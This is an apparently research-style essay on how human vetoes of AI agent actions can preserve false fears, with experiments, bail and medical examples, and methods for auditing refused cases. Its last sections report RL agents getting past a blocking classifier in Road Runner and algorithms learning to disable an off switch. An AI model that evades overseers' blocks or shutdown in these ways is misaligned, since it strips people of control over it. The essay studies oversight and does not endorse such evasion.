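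Overseers can easily do the same. Suppose a migration fails because the agent copied a large table while customers were using it. If the overseer concludes that large tables are dangerous, she will also refuse to let the agent migrate them overnight, when nobody is using them. Her rule prevents every failure of the kind she fears, so it looks like a good rule.

Rich and Gureckis also ran simulations to check whether a shortage of information alone caused the bias. A learning program that received feedback on the same share of rounds, but on randomly chosen ones, did not develop it. The bias arose when the missing information was about the options that the learner's own beliefs led it to avoid. Their fuller study, *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018), found that people kept developing the bias despite several interventions that should have helped. A general reminder to keep an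 open mind is therefore unlikely to be enough.

### Learning whom to trust

Much oversight involves deciding whether to trust someone's work, and this evidence is about trusting strangers. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, showed participants short videos of other people and asked whether they would trust each one in a game with money. Participants greatly underestimated how many would honour that trust, even when accurate estimates earned them money. Those who learned whether each person honoured trust, including the people they had not trusted, became less cynical than those who learned this only about the people they had trusted or about nobody.

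PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap* describes a study with 120 participants and 56 videos. A participant could keep €7.50 or give it to another person, in which case it grew to €30 and that person decided whether to share it equally. Participants expected 52% of people to share, but 80% did. With full feedback, their estimate rose to 71%.

Trusting breaks even when half of the others share, because a 50% chance of €15 is worth €7.50. Participants estimated that 52% would share, which made trusting seem worth €7.80, barely more than keeping the money, when it was actually worth €12. When people's estimates are this close to the break-even point, small doubts about someone's face can lead them to refuse.

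The participants were already cynical when they arrived at the laboratory, so the experiment doesn't prove that hidden outcomes made them cynical. A rival explanation, which Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* attributes to error management theory, is that people may underestimate others because misplaced trust is the worse mistake. If such caution were the only cause, seeing more outcomes should have changed their estimates little, but it changed them a lot. Estimates under full feedback were still nine points too low, though, so some caution may remain even when people see every outcome.

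### People often explore when it pays

Other evidence suggests that people correct false beliefs about risks more often than these experiments imply. Rich and Gureckis report that the original form of the hot stove effect, with a single option that sometimes turns out badly, has been surprisingly hard to produce in laboratories, but Denrell describes the experimental support as good. The best-documented cases involve many similar options that people must learn to tell apart. An overseer's fear of one new method that occasionally fails is closer to the single-option case, where the evidence is weaker.

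One reason for the difficulty is that people look for information when it is useful. In the first quarter of the bee game, players who could see the outcome only by harvesting chose to harvest from more hives than players who saw it either way. The first group was evidently willing to risk stings to learn, which a greedy rule would not allow.

In that game, however, players had good reason to explore. Each variety appeared four times. A player who knew that a quarter of varieties were dangerous would lose 1 cent on average on her first harvest from an unknown variety. But she would also learn for certain whether the next three harvests were safe, which was worth 4.5 cents on average. Trying an unknown variety would have been worthwhile even if each variety had appeared only twice. The migration overseer needed to expect 55 runs before trying one was worthwhile, because the possible loss from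 each run was 20 times the possible gain and she learned little from a single success. The game is therefore weak evidence about whether people will explore when they risk large losses and learn little from each attempt.

People are even less likely to explore when they have a comfortable alternative. Harris, Fiedler and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Preferences Through Exploitation*, gave people early evidence that made one of two options look better, then let them choose freely. The early bias lasted when most outcomes were good but not when most were bad. The overseer's old migration method is reliable, so most of her outcomes are good.

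### Warnings, dread and lost trust

Overseers often learn a fear from someone else. In another BeanFest experiment, Fazio and colleagues gave 75 students a handwritten note, supposedly from a successful earlier player. Some students read that round beans with few speckles were good, and others read that they were bad. A second note confirmed the advice, which was true for some students and false for others.

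Students who were falsely told that these beans were good soon learned otherwise, and by the fourth encounter they avoided the beans as often as students who had been correctly warned. Most students who were falsely told that the beans were bad never discovered the error. Fewer of them tried the first of these beans, the proportion who tried one hardly changed over fifteen encounters, and they did much worse than the other three groups in the final test. In an earlier version with a milder note and no confirmation, only about half of the students believed the advice, and the effect appeared only among those who did.

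Hearsay can also keep influencing people after they have direct experience. Zarolia, Weisbuch and McRae (2017) had people play repeatedly with a partner who either honoured their trust or betrayed it. Even after dozens of exchanges, a brief description of something the partner had supposedly done influenced how much money people entrusted to the partner. So if an overseer has heard an alarming story about an agent, a dozen clean runs may change her beliefs less than they would change those of the ideal reasoner in the earlier calculations.

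Some hazards frighten people even before anyone has told a story about them. In the 1980s, the psychologist Paul Slovic showed that dread and unfamiliarity strongly influence how risky a hazard seems to laypeople. Dread is strongest for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and unfamiliarity for those that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Experts' risk ratings followed expected deaths more closely than laypeople's did.

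Dread and unfamiliarity affect an overseer differently. Dread is partly a risk preference, since she may reasonably mind losing every customer's records at once more than losing the same number in separate small accidents. It matters here only if it also inflates her estimate of how often the loss occurs. Unfamiliarity is closer to a pure lack of evidence, and a veto prolongs it. A migration method that she has vetoed for three years is no longer new, but it is as unfamiliar as it was on the first day because nobody has run it.

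In 1993, Slovic also argued that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students to rate how 45 imagined news items about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers, and the bad news had more effect than the good. He added that distrust tends to sustain itself because people avoid those they distrust and so never see them behave well, which is the hot stove effect applied to institutions.

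White and Eiser challenged the idea that this asymmetry is a general law. In their 2005 work, it depended on how specific the information was and how dangerous people thought the industry was. They later suggested that people judge a risk manager on how well he tells danger from safety and whether he tends to err towards caution. On this account, an agent that has correctly flagged several risky jobs may gain trust quickly, and one failure need not cancel a long record. It is common for an overseer to lose trust after a single failure, but system designers shouldn't assume that every overseer will.

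### Rare disasters and near misses

The experiments so far suggest that people who approve come to hold accurate beliefs because they find out when they are wrong, but this can take a very long time when failures are rare. Suppose a migration method fails 6% of the time, which is often enough to justify a veto. Of the overseers who approve ten runs, 54% will see no failure, so all their observations will suggest that the method is perfect.

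Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev found in 2004 that people who learn from experience tend to give rare events too little weight. Some participants read the outcomes and probabilities of two options. Others pressed buttons to sample the outcomes as often as they liked before choosing. In one problem, people chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most of those who read the description took the certain loss, while most of those who sampled took the gamble. This happens partly because people draw small samples, which often contain no rare event.

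The problem gets worse as failures become rarer and more damaging. If a method gains 1 unit when it succeeds but fails once in a thousand runs and loses 2,000 units each time, it loses about 1 unit per run on average. An overseer who approves a hundred runs still has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. Her false confidence in the method will last about as long as another overseer's unfounded fear of a safe one, and the failure that finally corrects it may put the company out of business.

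People often take near misses as reassurance rather than as warnings. Dillon and Tinsley reported in 2008 that people who knew earlier missions had escaped harm by luck made riskier choices than people who didn't. Their participants included NASA personnel and students. An overseer who sees an agent nearly overwrite the live database may conclude that the safeguards work, when it was a network delay that prevented the overwrite.

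An overseer's past decisions therefore suggest which way she is likely to be wrong. If she usually refuses an action, any false belief she still holds about it is probably too pessimistic. If she usually approves it and the possible harm is rare, her belief is more likely to be too optimistic. The same person can make both errors about different actions.

### How users of AI agents change with experience

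The largest data set on real approvals comes from Anthropic, which records how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

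Unlike a veto, an interruption comes after the agent has started, so the user has usually seen at least part of what it was doing. Users who move from vetoes to interruptions give up some protection, but they get more evidence about the agent.

These figures may reflect cautious users quitting rather than fear of agents fading with use, because only people who keep using the agent reach 750 sessions. Suppose that 20% of newcomers always let the agent run freely and 80% never do. If five in eight of the cautious group gave up and everyone else stayed, the share who let it run freely would double to 40% without anyone changing their mind. The data at 750 sessions would be missing anyone who tried the agent twice, had a bad experience and left, which is the kind of person the hot stove effect describes.

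Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests one way people might become cautious overseers. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those by users Claude rated as novices ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Each instruction from an expert also led to about twelve actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Novices therefore see less of what the agent can do and give up more often when it struggles. The figures cover single sessions, so they don't establish whether the novices came back.

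Among people who use the agent, approving too much seems more common than refusing too much. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39% of plans. About a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were working in a practice environment rather than on their own code, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the setting alone probably doesn't explain a gap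 that large. The study counted only missed dangers, so it doesn't show how often people or the classifier refuse something harmless.

Since August 2026, this classifier has been the default reviewer for new sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. Migrating a company's live records is one such change. Human vetoes are therefore becoming concentrated in work where the possible harm is large, cases are few and false fears are hardest to correct.

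### From student games to professional overseers

The games probably understate the problem for professional overseers. A student deciding whether to accept a bean has only a few points at stake, makes the same kind of choice again within seconds, and isn't blamed for a bad bean. An overseer may decide only once a month, about something that could get her fired. If she approves a migration that fails, she will have to explain it, but if she refuses one, few managers will ask about the savings it might have brought.

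Other differences should help professionals avoid or correct false beliefs. They can read documentation, examine the code, run the method on a copy of the data or hear about another team's results. A database engineer who understands why a migration failed is also less likely to blame the wrong feature than a beekeeper in the experiments. The values of the beans and bees were arbitrary, so participants could not predict them by understanding causes.

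Direct evidence from working life is thinner but suggests that experience and habit matter there too. Denrell cites a study in which Dittmar and Duchin used field data to argue that the hot stove effect can explain how much risk company executives take. Larcom, Rauch and Willems found in 2017 that when a strike on the London Underground forced commuters to try other routes, some never went back to their old one. These commuters had not found the better route before the strike, even though they made the journey almost every working day and had a personal stake in improving it.

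The direction of the effect therefore probably carries over to professionals, but its size may not. Even so, the games offer a rough starting point for guessing how many of an overseer's fears are false. Players in the bee game with hidden outcomes thought that 35.8% of hives were dangerous when only 25% were, so at least 30% of the danger they perceived did not exist. With full feedback, the figure was 11%. In the first BeanFest experiment, assuming good and bad beans were equally common, about a third of the beans that players called bad were good.

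That proportion depends heavily on what share of the proposals are good. If nine beans in ten had been good and players had made errors at the same rates, 82% of the beans they called bad would have been good. A capable agent that mostly proposes sensible actions puts its overseer in this position. Even if she judges far better than the players did, a large share of the few actions she refuses may be harmless.

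The starting figure should then be adjusted for where the particular fear came from. A fear based on many observed failures of the same method, under the same conditions, is probably accurate. A fear based on a single early failure deserves more doubt, particularly if the overseer stopped approving the method straight afterwards. More doubt is also warranted if the fear came from a colleague who never ran the method either, or if she has generalized from a failure to a whole category of jobs. The migration overseer has never seen the new method run, so her 10% must come from a warning, a resemblance to something else or a general unease about new tools. Asking her which takes a minute and requires no trial.

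## Checking a record of vetoes for hidden mistakes

Knowing where an overseer's fear came from gives a reason to trust or doubt it, but only outcomes can test it. Her record contains outcomes only for the actions she approved. Four methods can work around the missing outcomes, and each depends on assumptions that can be wrong.

Suppose a hosting company's AI agents proposed 10,000 database migrations last year. Its reviewers approved 9,000, of which 90 failed, and refused the other 1,000. As before, a success gains 1 unit and a failure loses 20, so a migration is worth running if its risk of failure is below 4.8%. The company wants to know whether its reviewers were right to refuse those 1,000.

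### Why approved cases cannot vouch for refused ones

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A record has selective labels when past decisions determined which outcomes anyone observed. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system then come from the decisions that system should improve.

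*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) defines the problem formally. Each case has a true outcome Y\*, which is what would happen if someone approved it. The decision D is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The recorded outcome Y equals Y\* when D = 1 and is blank when D = 0. The decision can depend on recorded features X and on unrecorded features U that the decision-maker saw.

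If q is the failure rate that the refused migrations would have had, the failure rate of all the company's proposals is

P(approved) × P(failure if approved) + P(refused) × q = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × q.

The record doesn't determine q, the share of refused migrations that would have failed. If q is 1%, the average refused migration was worth 1 − 21 × 0.01 = 0.79 units, so the 1,000 refusals gave up 790 units. If q is 50%, the average was 1 − 21 × 0.5 = −9.5 units, so the refusals saved the company 9,500 units. The record would look the same in both cases. A skilled team that weeds out dangerous jobs and a frightened team that turns away safe ones could both have a 1% failure rate among approved migrations.

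The same gap can mislead people who audit AI systems. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be too high where accuracy matters most. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, so an assessment under the Act based on such figures could be wrong.

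A model that learns only from approved cases can become more wrong as the cases it approves turn out well. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a lending example in which every applicant would repay. Applicants come in two types, and the model has a single adjustable number, which raises the score of one type by as much as it lowers the score of the other. The model starts out slightly favouring the type that makes up 10% of applicants, so it lends only to them, and they all repay. Retraining on those repayments pushes the number to its maximum, which makes the model as confident as it can be that the other 90% would default.

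Statisticians can correct for selection if the record includes everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if every kind of case had some chance of approval (a condition called overlap). Vetoes often violate both conditions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, a 2018 paper by De-Arteaga and colleagues, argues that standard corrections often fail even when the record leaves nothing out. A lack of overlap is enough to make them fail. If reviewers always refuse migrations that use a certain compression format, the record has no approved ones that could be given extra weight to represent those refused.

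### Comparing lenient and strict overseers

Different reviewers may decide the same case differently, so a migration that one team refused might have run if another team had received it. Suppose the company had assigned its 10,000 proposals at random to two teams:

| | Proposals | Approved | Failed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict team | 5,000 | 4,250 | 40 | 750 |
| Lenient team | 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 250 |

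The lenient team approved 500 more migrations than the strict team and had 10 more failures. Since the teams received similar proposals, the extra migrations presumably account for the extra failures, so their failure rate is 10/500, or 2%. That is below the break-even risk, so the strict team was apparently wrong to refuse these migrations.

This reasoning fails if a manager sends the hard jobs to the careful team. It also fails if the two teams fear different things, because the 500 is then the number of migrations only the lenient team would approve minus the number only the careful team would approve, rather than a set of real migrations. Finally, it fails if the lenient team affects the results in some other way, such as by supervising its runs more closely.

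Even with perfect random assignment, 10 extra failures is so few that, allowing for chance, the data fit anything from no extra failures to about 29, or 5.8% of the 500. The company would need about ten times as many proposals to narrow the range to roughly 0.8% to 3.2%, all below the break-even risk. The comparison also covers only jobs the teams disagree on. About half of the 1,000 refusals are jobs that both teams would have refused, and nobody has seen how those would turn out.

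Chen and colleagues give a formula that divides the difference in failures per proposal (1% − 0.8%) by the difference in approval rates (95% − 85%), which again gives 2%. They prove that this is the failure rate of all the proposals if, among jobs that look alike on paper, the gap between the teams' approval rates is unrelated to the true risk. Under that assumption, the company should expect 200 failures if it approved every job. Only 90 occurred, so the 1,000 refused jobs would have produced the other 110, which makes q equal to 11%. The strict team's extra refusals would still be mistakes, but the jobs that both teams refuse would fail about 20% of the time, so those vetoes would be justified.

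Chen and colleagues themselves consider the assumptions behind an exact answer too strong. Reviewers with any ability to tell risky jobs from safe ones will probably disagree most about borderline jobs, which would violate one of these assumptions.

The best-studied version of this comparison comes from courts. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court has to release a defendant to find out whether they would return for trial, so jailing someone hides the outcome, just as a veto does.

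Lakkaraju and colleagues devised a method called contraction to compare judges with an algorithm. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, while a stricter judge with a similar caseload releases 800. The researchers take the lenient judge's 900 and let the algorithm jail the 100 it rates as riskiest. They then count how many of the remaining 800 failed to return to court and compare that with the number who failed to return among the stricter judge's 800. They don't have to guess any outcomes, because the court knows whether each of the 900 returned.

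Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this idea in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), with data on more than 750,000 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear. In the researchers' simulations, following the algorithm could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with no change in the number jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear.

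Contraction can only make a lenient judge stricter, so it gives direct evidence of wrong approvals but not of wrong refusals by the most lenient judges. The 41.9% figure depends on releasing people whom judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved from the records of similar defendants who went free.

The main objection is that judges see things missing from the data, such as a defendant's manner or whether family members came to court. If judges use this information well, the defendants they jail are more dangerous than they appear from the data, and the outcomes filled in for them are too favourable. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. Releasing defendants according to these predictions gave better results than the judges' actual decisions, so other influences on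 the judges seem to have made their decisions worse overall.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could see an algorithm's advice and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, so the objection holds for some judges. A company should not dismiss a reviewer's unexplained vetoes just because most people's hunches perform poorly.

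Judges may also care about outcomes other than whether a defendant returns to court, such as violent crime. That would be a difference in risk preference, but an algorithm that predicts only failures to appear could wrongly count it as an error. Similarly, reviewers who object to a migration because it exposes customers' data would look mistaken in a record that contains only failed runs.

Researchers can also extend the comparison beyond the most lenient judge. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used the nearly random assignment of judges in New York City to estimate the average risk of misconduct among all defendants of each race, by projecting the trend across judges to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. About two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants came from the judges' decisions rather than from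 differences in risk. A company could use the same method to check whether reviewers refuse one agent's proposals more often than its failures justify. The projection is most reliable when some reviewers already approve nearly everything.

### Comparing places with and without the rule

If all the reviewers follow the same rule, none of them approves the kinds of cases the others veto, so the outcomes of those cases stay missing. A comparison with another company, or with a subsidiary that never adopted the rule, may supply them. In medicine, such a comparison exposed a harmful mistake.

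In 1998, British government advisers recommended that children from families with allergies eat no peanuts before the age of three. The American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice for high-risk children in 2000. Peanuts can cause severe reactions, and it seemed plausible that very young children were more likely to become allergic. But parents who followed the advice could not find out how eating peanuts early would have affected their children. In surveys, the rate of peanut allergy among American children rose from 0.4% in 1997 to 1.4% in 2008, which could easily seem a reason for even more caution.

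Israeli parents commonly gave their babies peanut snacks. In 2008, Du Toit, Katz and colleagues compared about 5,000 Jewish schoolchildren in Britain with a similar number in Israel, so that differences in ancestry would matter less. By nine months, 69% of Israeli babies had eaten peanut, compared with 10% of British babies. Yet 1.85% of the British children were allergic to peanuts, and only 0.17% of the Israeli children were.

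This method assumes that the two places would have had the same results under the same rule. Britain and Israel also differ in climate, diet and medical practice, and parents may feed peanuts to babies more freely where allergies are rare. The tenfold gap in peanut allergy was therefore a strong reason to run a trial, but it did not prove that the difference in rules caused the gap. When a place changes its rule, other things often change at the same time. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that jail populations fell in some places after they adopted risk-assessment tools, but that the tools' effect is hard to separate from that of wider prosecution reforms.

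Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues published that trial, called LEAP, in 2015. They recruited 640 babies between four and eleven months old who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both, the kind of children the advice was meant to protect. They randomly assigned the babies to eat peanut regularly or avoid it until the age of five. By then, 17.2% of the avoiders had a peanut allergy, compared with 3.2% of the eaters. Among the children whose skin reacted slightly to peanut at the start, the figures were 35.3% and 10.6%. The two groups had similar numbers of serious medical problems, and no child died.

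The researchers excluded babies with stronger skin reactions, so the trial cannot show how early peanuts would affect them. Among the other babies, avoidance had helped to cause the allergy it was meant to prevent. In the migration example, a veto only leaves a false fear in place, but here it also produced new cases of allergy that seemed to confirm the fear.

The American Academy of Pediatrics had already withdrawn its advice in 2008 for lack of evidence. In 2017, new American guidelines recommended giving high-risk babies peanut from about four to six months, after an allergy test. Gabryszewski and colleagues reported in 2025 that diagnoses of peanut allergy among young American children were about 40% lower than before the guidelines changed, though a comparison over time cannot rule out other causes.

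### Auditing refused cases at random

An overseer can observe some of the missing outcomes by approving a small random share of the cases she would otherwise refuse. Random selection gives each of these cases some chance of approval, which restores overlap. It also prevents unrecorded features from influencing which of them run, so this method needs the weakest assumptions of the four.

Suppose backups make all 1,000 refused migrations reversible, with a loss no greater than the 20 units already counted for a failure. The head of the review team agrees to run 5% of them, or 50, chosen by a random number generator. She approves these under her own authority, and 1 fails.

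The estimated failure rate is 1/50, or 2%, so the best guess is that about 20 of the 1,000 refused migrations would have failed. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 10.6%. Its upper end is the rate at which a sample of 50 would contain at most one failure only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)^50 + 50p(1 − p)^49 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.106.

Its lower end is the rate at which a sample would contain at least one failure only 2.5% of the time.

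The result is evidence against a reviewer's belief that refused jobs fail 10% of the time. If they did, a sample of 50 would contain at most one failure only about 3% of the time. The result also counts against the 11% estimate that followed from the stronger assumption about the two teams. But it does not prove that the refusals were mistakes, because even if the true rate were exactly the break-even 4.8%, a sample of 50 would contain at most one failure about 31% of the time.

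If a reviewer regards the refused jobs as alike, the audit's 49 successes and one failure add 29 units to her balance. If her estimate of 10% has the weight of ten imagined cases, the balance rises from −11 to +18, and she should now approve. If it has the weight of a thousand, the balance rises only from −1,100 to −1,071. To convince sceptics without relying on anyone's prior belief, the company would need to audit about 250 of the refused jobs. Five failures among them would again give an estimate of 2%, but the upper end of the interval would be about 4.6%.

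Audits usually go wrong in how people carry them out:

- The overseer must exclude any case she considers too harmful before the draw. If she looks at the selected cases and removes the frightening ones, the audit will measure only the ones that did not frighten her.
- The result covers only the cases that were in the draw. A 2% failure rate among reversible migrations does not show how often irreversible ones fail, and some harms are too grave to test this way at all.
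- Staff must run the audited jobs as they would run any other. If an engineer watches each one and fixes problems as they appear, the measured failure rate will be too low.
- An average can hide a dangerous minority. The refused jobs could include 20 that always fail and 980 that never do, so someone should find out what caused the one failure before approving the rest.

The share of would-be refusals that an overseer should approve can also change over time. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) studies a decision-maker who weighs the losses incurred while learning against the later benefit. When the cases are indistinguishable, the best policy is to approve while the estimated chance of success is above a threshold, and to raise that threshold as outcomes accumulate. So an overseer should be most willing to approve doubtful cases early on, when she learns most from each result.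 An audit estimates how refused cases turn out on average, so testing one particular method requires a separately designed trial.

### Bounding what nobody can observe

Even without a lenient reviewer, a comparable company or a harmless way to run an audit, the company can still work out the best and worst cases. If none of the 1,000 refused migrations would have failed, the failure rate of all 10,000 proposals is 0.9%, and if all of them would have failed, it is 10.9%. These bounds hold however the reviewers chose which migrations to refuse, but the failure rate for the refused migrations alone could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

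Other facts can narrow the bounds. Chen and colleagues use differences between decision-makers to derive bounds without the strong assumption that an exact answer requires. The lenient team had 50 failures and 250 refusals among its 5,000 proposals, so between 1% and 6% of its proposals would fail if all were approved. If the proposals were assigned at random, the same range applies to all 10,000, apart from sampling error, which gives between 100 and 600 failures. Since 90 occurred among the approved jobs, the refused ones would account for between 10 and 510, and q lies between 1% and 51%.

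This range still doesn't show whether the vetoes were justified. On average, they were worthwhile only if at least 48 of the 1,000 migrations would have failed, which is nearly five times the failure rate of the approved ones. The company can ask the reviewers what made the vetoed migrations that much riskier. If they can say only that the migrations were unfamiliar, their case is weak.

Bounds are sometimes enough to justify a change. Liu, Molinari and Velez test whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make a decision rule the best available. If none would, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups of people affected, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Valdrighi and colleagues use bounds to train a lending model. They use the real outcomes of accepted applicants and, for rejected ones, assume roughly the worst within the range that the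 lender considers possible. In their simulations, the model performed nearly as well as one trained on every outcome.

However, someone has to justify a narrow range. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in the missing outcomes relies on assumptions that nobody can verify.

Coma care shows how hard it can be to find these mistakes. Many patients whose hearts have stopped and restarted remain in a coma. If doctors expect a poor recovery, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, which can look like proof that the doctors were right. Doctors call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. It is harder to detect than an ordinary veto because the record shows a death, when the outcome that would test the prediction, how the patient would have done on life support, is unknown.

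*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,497 such patients. For 1,429 of them, or 57%, nobody can know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors limited the treatment or something else intervened, such as multiple organ failure. Researchers have often counted patients like these 1,429 as failed recoveries. A model trained on that record largely learns to predict when doctors limit treatment rather than which patients could recover.

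To fill the gap, three to five experts had read a summary of each of these patients and estimated the chance of recovery under continued treatment. Shen and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy on the patients with known outcomes could give quite different chances of recovery for the others. Moving a model closer to the experts' estimates generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes. The researchers treat the estimates as evidence of what experts believe, not as the truth. This caution is right because the experts presumably learned to judge such patients in hospitals that also withdrew life support.

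In 2016, Elmer and colleagues estimated how many recoveries were lost when doctors withdrew life support within three days because they expected severe brain damage. They compared these patients with similar patients who continued treatment, and estimated that 26% of the first group would otherwise have survived and 16% would have recovered well enough to function. Across the United States, that would mean about 2,300 people die each year because of early withdrawal, nearly 1,500 of whom might have had a good recovery.

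These figures could be too high. The researchers could match patients only on recorded facts, and doctors at the bedside may have noticed signs of severe damage that nobody recorded. The bail objection applies here too, probably more strongly, because a doctor spends far longer examining a patient than a judge spends seeing a defendant. Studies from Italy and South Korea, where doctors seldom withdrew life support, help show how often a bad sign is wrong. They also show that many patients who survive have severe disabilities. Some families would reasonably choose to avoid that outcome even if they knew the true odds.

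### Warning signs in the record

Some features of a record suggest which vetoes to examine first, before anyone runs an audit.

When overseers always veto a kind of action, those vetoes deserve attention because they leave no outcomes to compare, and unanimity can make them look well founded. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in the missing outcomes as bad when experts consistently refuse a kind of case and their consistency is believed to come from expertise. If the experts all inherited the same untested fear, this method would record the fear as fact. One can check for this by asking when anyone last saw such a case go ahead. Unanimous refusals to let an agent delete a whole drive don't need this check, since everyone knows what would happen.

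It is also a bad sign if reviewers never state a probability. "Too risky" could mean 5% or 50%, so no result clearly contradicts it. If reviewers write down a number for every proposal, including those they approve, the company can compare their estimates with what happened. Suppose they gave 500 approved migrations an average failure risk of 4%, which implies about 20 failures. If only 5 occurred, they overstated the risk fourfold. If they overstate it by the same factor for the jobs they refuse, an estimate of 10% should be 2.5%, which is below the break-even risk. But they may judge unfamiliar jobs better or worse than familiar ones, so this comparison can justify an audit but not replace it.

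Finally, there may be no approved case that resembles the refused one. If reviewers refuse a migration of 50 million rows but have approved several of 40 million, the approved ones provide some evidence about the risk. If they refuse every migration that uses a new compression format, the record contains no such evidence. The company would learn more from a few audited runs with that format than from another year of its usual records.

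## What a learner should infer from a veto

An audit can show whether an overseer's refusals were mistaken on average, but a reward learner has to interpret each veto as it arrives. If the database agent takes a veto as proof that the new migration method is bad, it adopts the overseer's mistaken fear, but if it dismisses the veto as a mistake, it may disregard something she cares about. The simplest training methods don't try to distinguish vetoes based on mistakes from vetoes that reflect what the overseer cares about.

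### Copying the overseer's blocks

One option is to train a classifier to imitate the overseer, as Saunders and colleagues did in their Atari experiments. When the human blocked a move, a safe one replaced it, and the agent received a penalty instead of its normal reward. The system stored each screen and move with the label "blocked" or "allowed", and the classifier learned to predict the label.

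The researchers cared most about never missing a catastrophe. Their classifier scores each move, and the system blocks any move that scores above a threshold. One can start with a threshold so low that the system blocks many harmless moves, then raise it until the agent can learn the game.

In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. The same classifier also blocked every attempt by new agents, including an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for going there. The blocking had to be permanent because, even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of attempting the forbidden move still varied between one in a billion and 30%. The attempts became rarer only when the researchers switched off the agent's learning, which suggests that the agent kept forgetting the penalty.

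In Road Runner, the agent had an incentive to get past the classifier because it could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by playing the second. The final classifier cut the death rate to a fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but some deaths still occurred.

Saunders and colleagues also give a formula for the labour involved:

human time = time per decision × decisions per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

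In Pong this came to 0.8 seconds per decision × 166 decisions per example × 120 examples, or about 4.4 hours. The time was short because an untrained agent tries the forbidden move often. An agent that had already learned to avoid the move would try it about once in 100,000 decisions, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the human might have to watch for at least a year.

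The share of blocks that are mistakes also rises as catastrophes become rarer. Suppose an overseer catches every catastrophe but wrongly blocks one harmless action in a thousand. About 14% of her blocks are mistakes if there are 166 decisions per catastrophe, and about 99% if there are 100,000. A classifier that learns from vetoes of a capable agent could therefore learn mostly from errors.

The Atari experiments largely avoided this problem because the researchers chose only catastrophes that a human could see coming and prevent at the last moment. The migration overseer has to predict a failure that she has never seen. If she blocks every migration by the new method, a classifier trained on her decisions will learn to block them all too.

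The usual checks would not reveal the error. The researchers let the classifier take over once it predicted human decisions well on examples held back from training. Here the overseer's decisions on those examples would reflect the same fear, so the classifier would pass. It would then keep blocking even after she had changed her mind or left the company.

Saunders and colleagues suggest that labels include explanations of what caused a catastrophe, to help the classifier learn from fewer examples. Explanations would also help with false fears, because an engineer can check a claim such as "the new tool drops rows when customers are using the table" but can't check a block that comes without a reason.

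### Ignoring a veto or penalising the agent for it

Without an added penalty, an agent's response to a blocked action depends on how it learns. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares common algorithms when a supervisor or a constraint changes the chosen action. Q-learning and one version of a similar algorithm, Sarsa, learn as if nothing would change their actions. Another version of Sarsa learns to avoid situations where its actions will be changed. Evolution strategies, which use only the total reward, learn to avoid changes in any way that raises it. In a test with an off switch, Q-learning and the first version of Sarsa left the switch alone, while the second version and evolution strategies disabled it.

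An agent that ignores vetoes would keep proposing the migration, which at least gives the overseer more chances to approve it. However, Langlois and Everitt's proof that Q-learning finds the true values requires the agent to keep carrying out every action, which a standing veto prevents.

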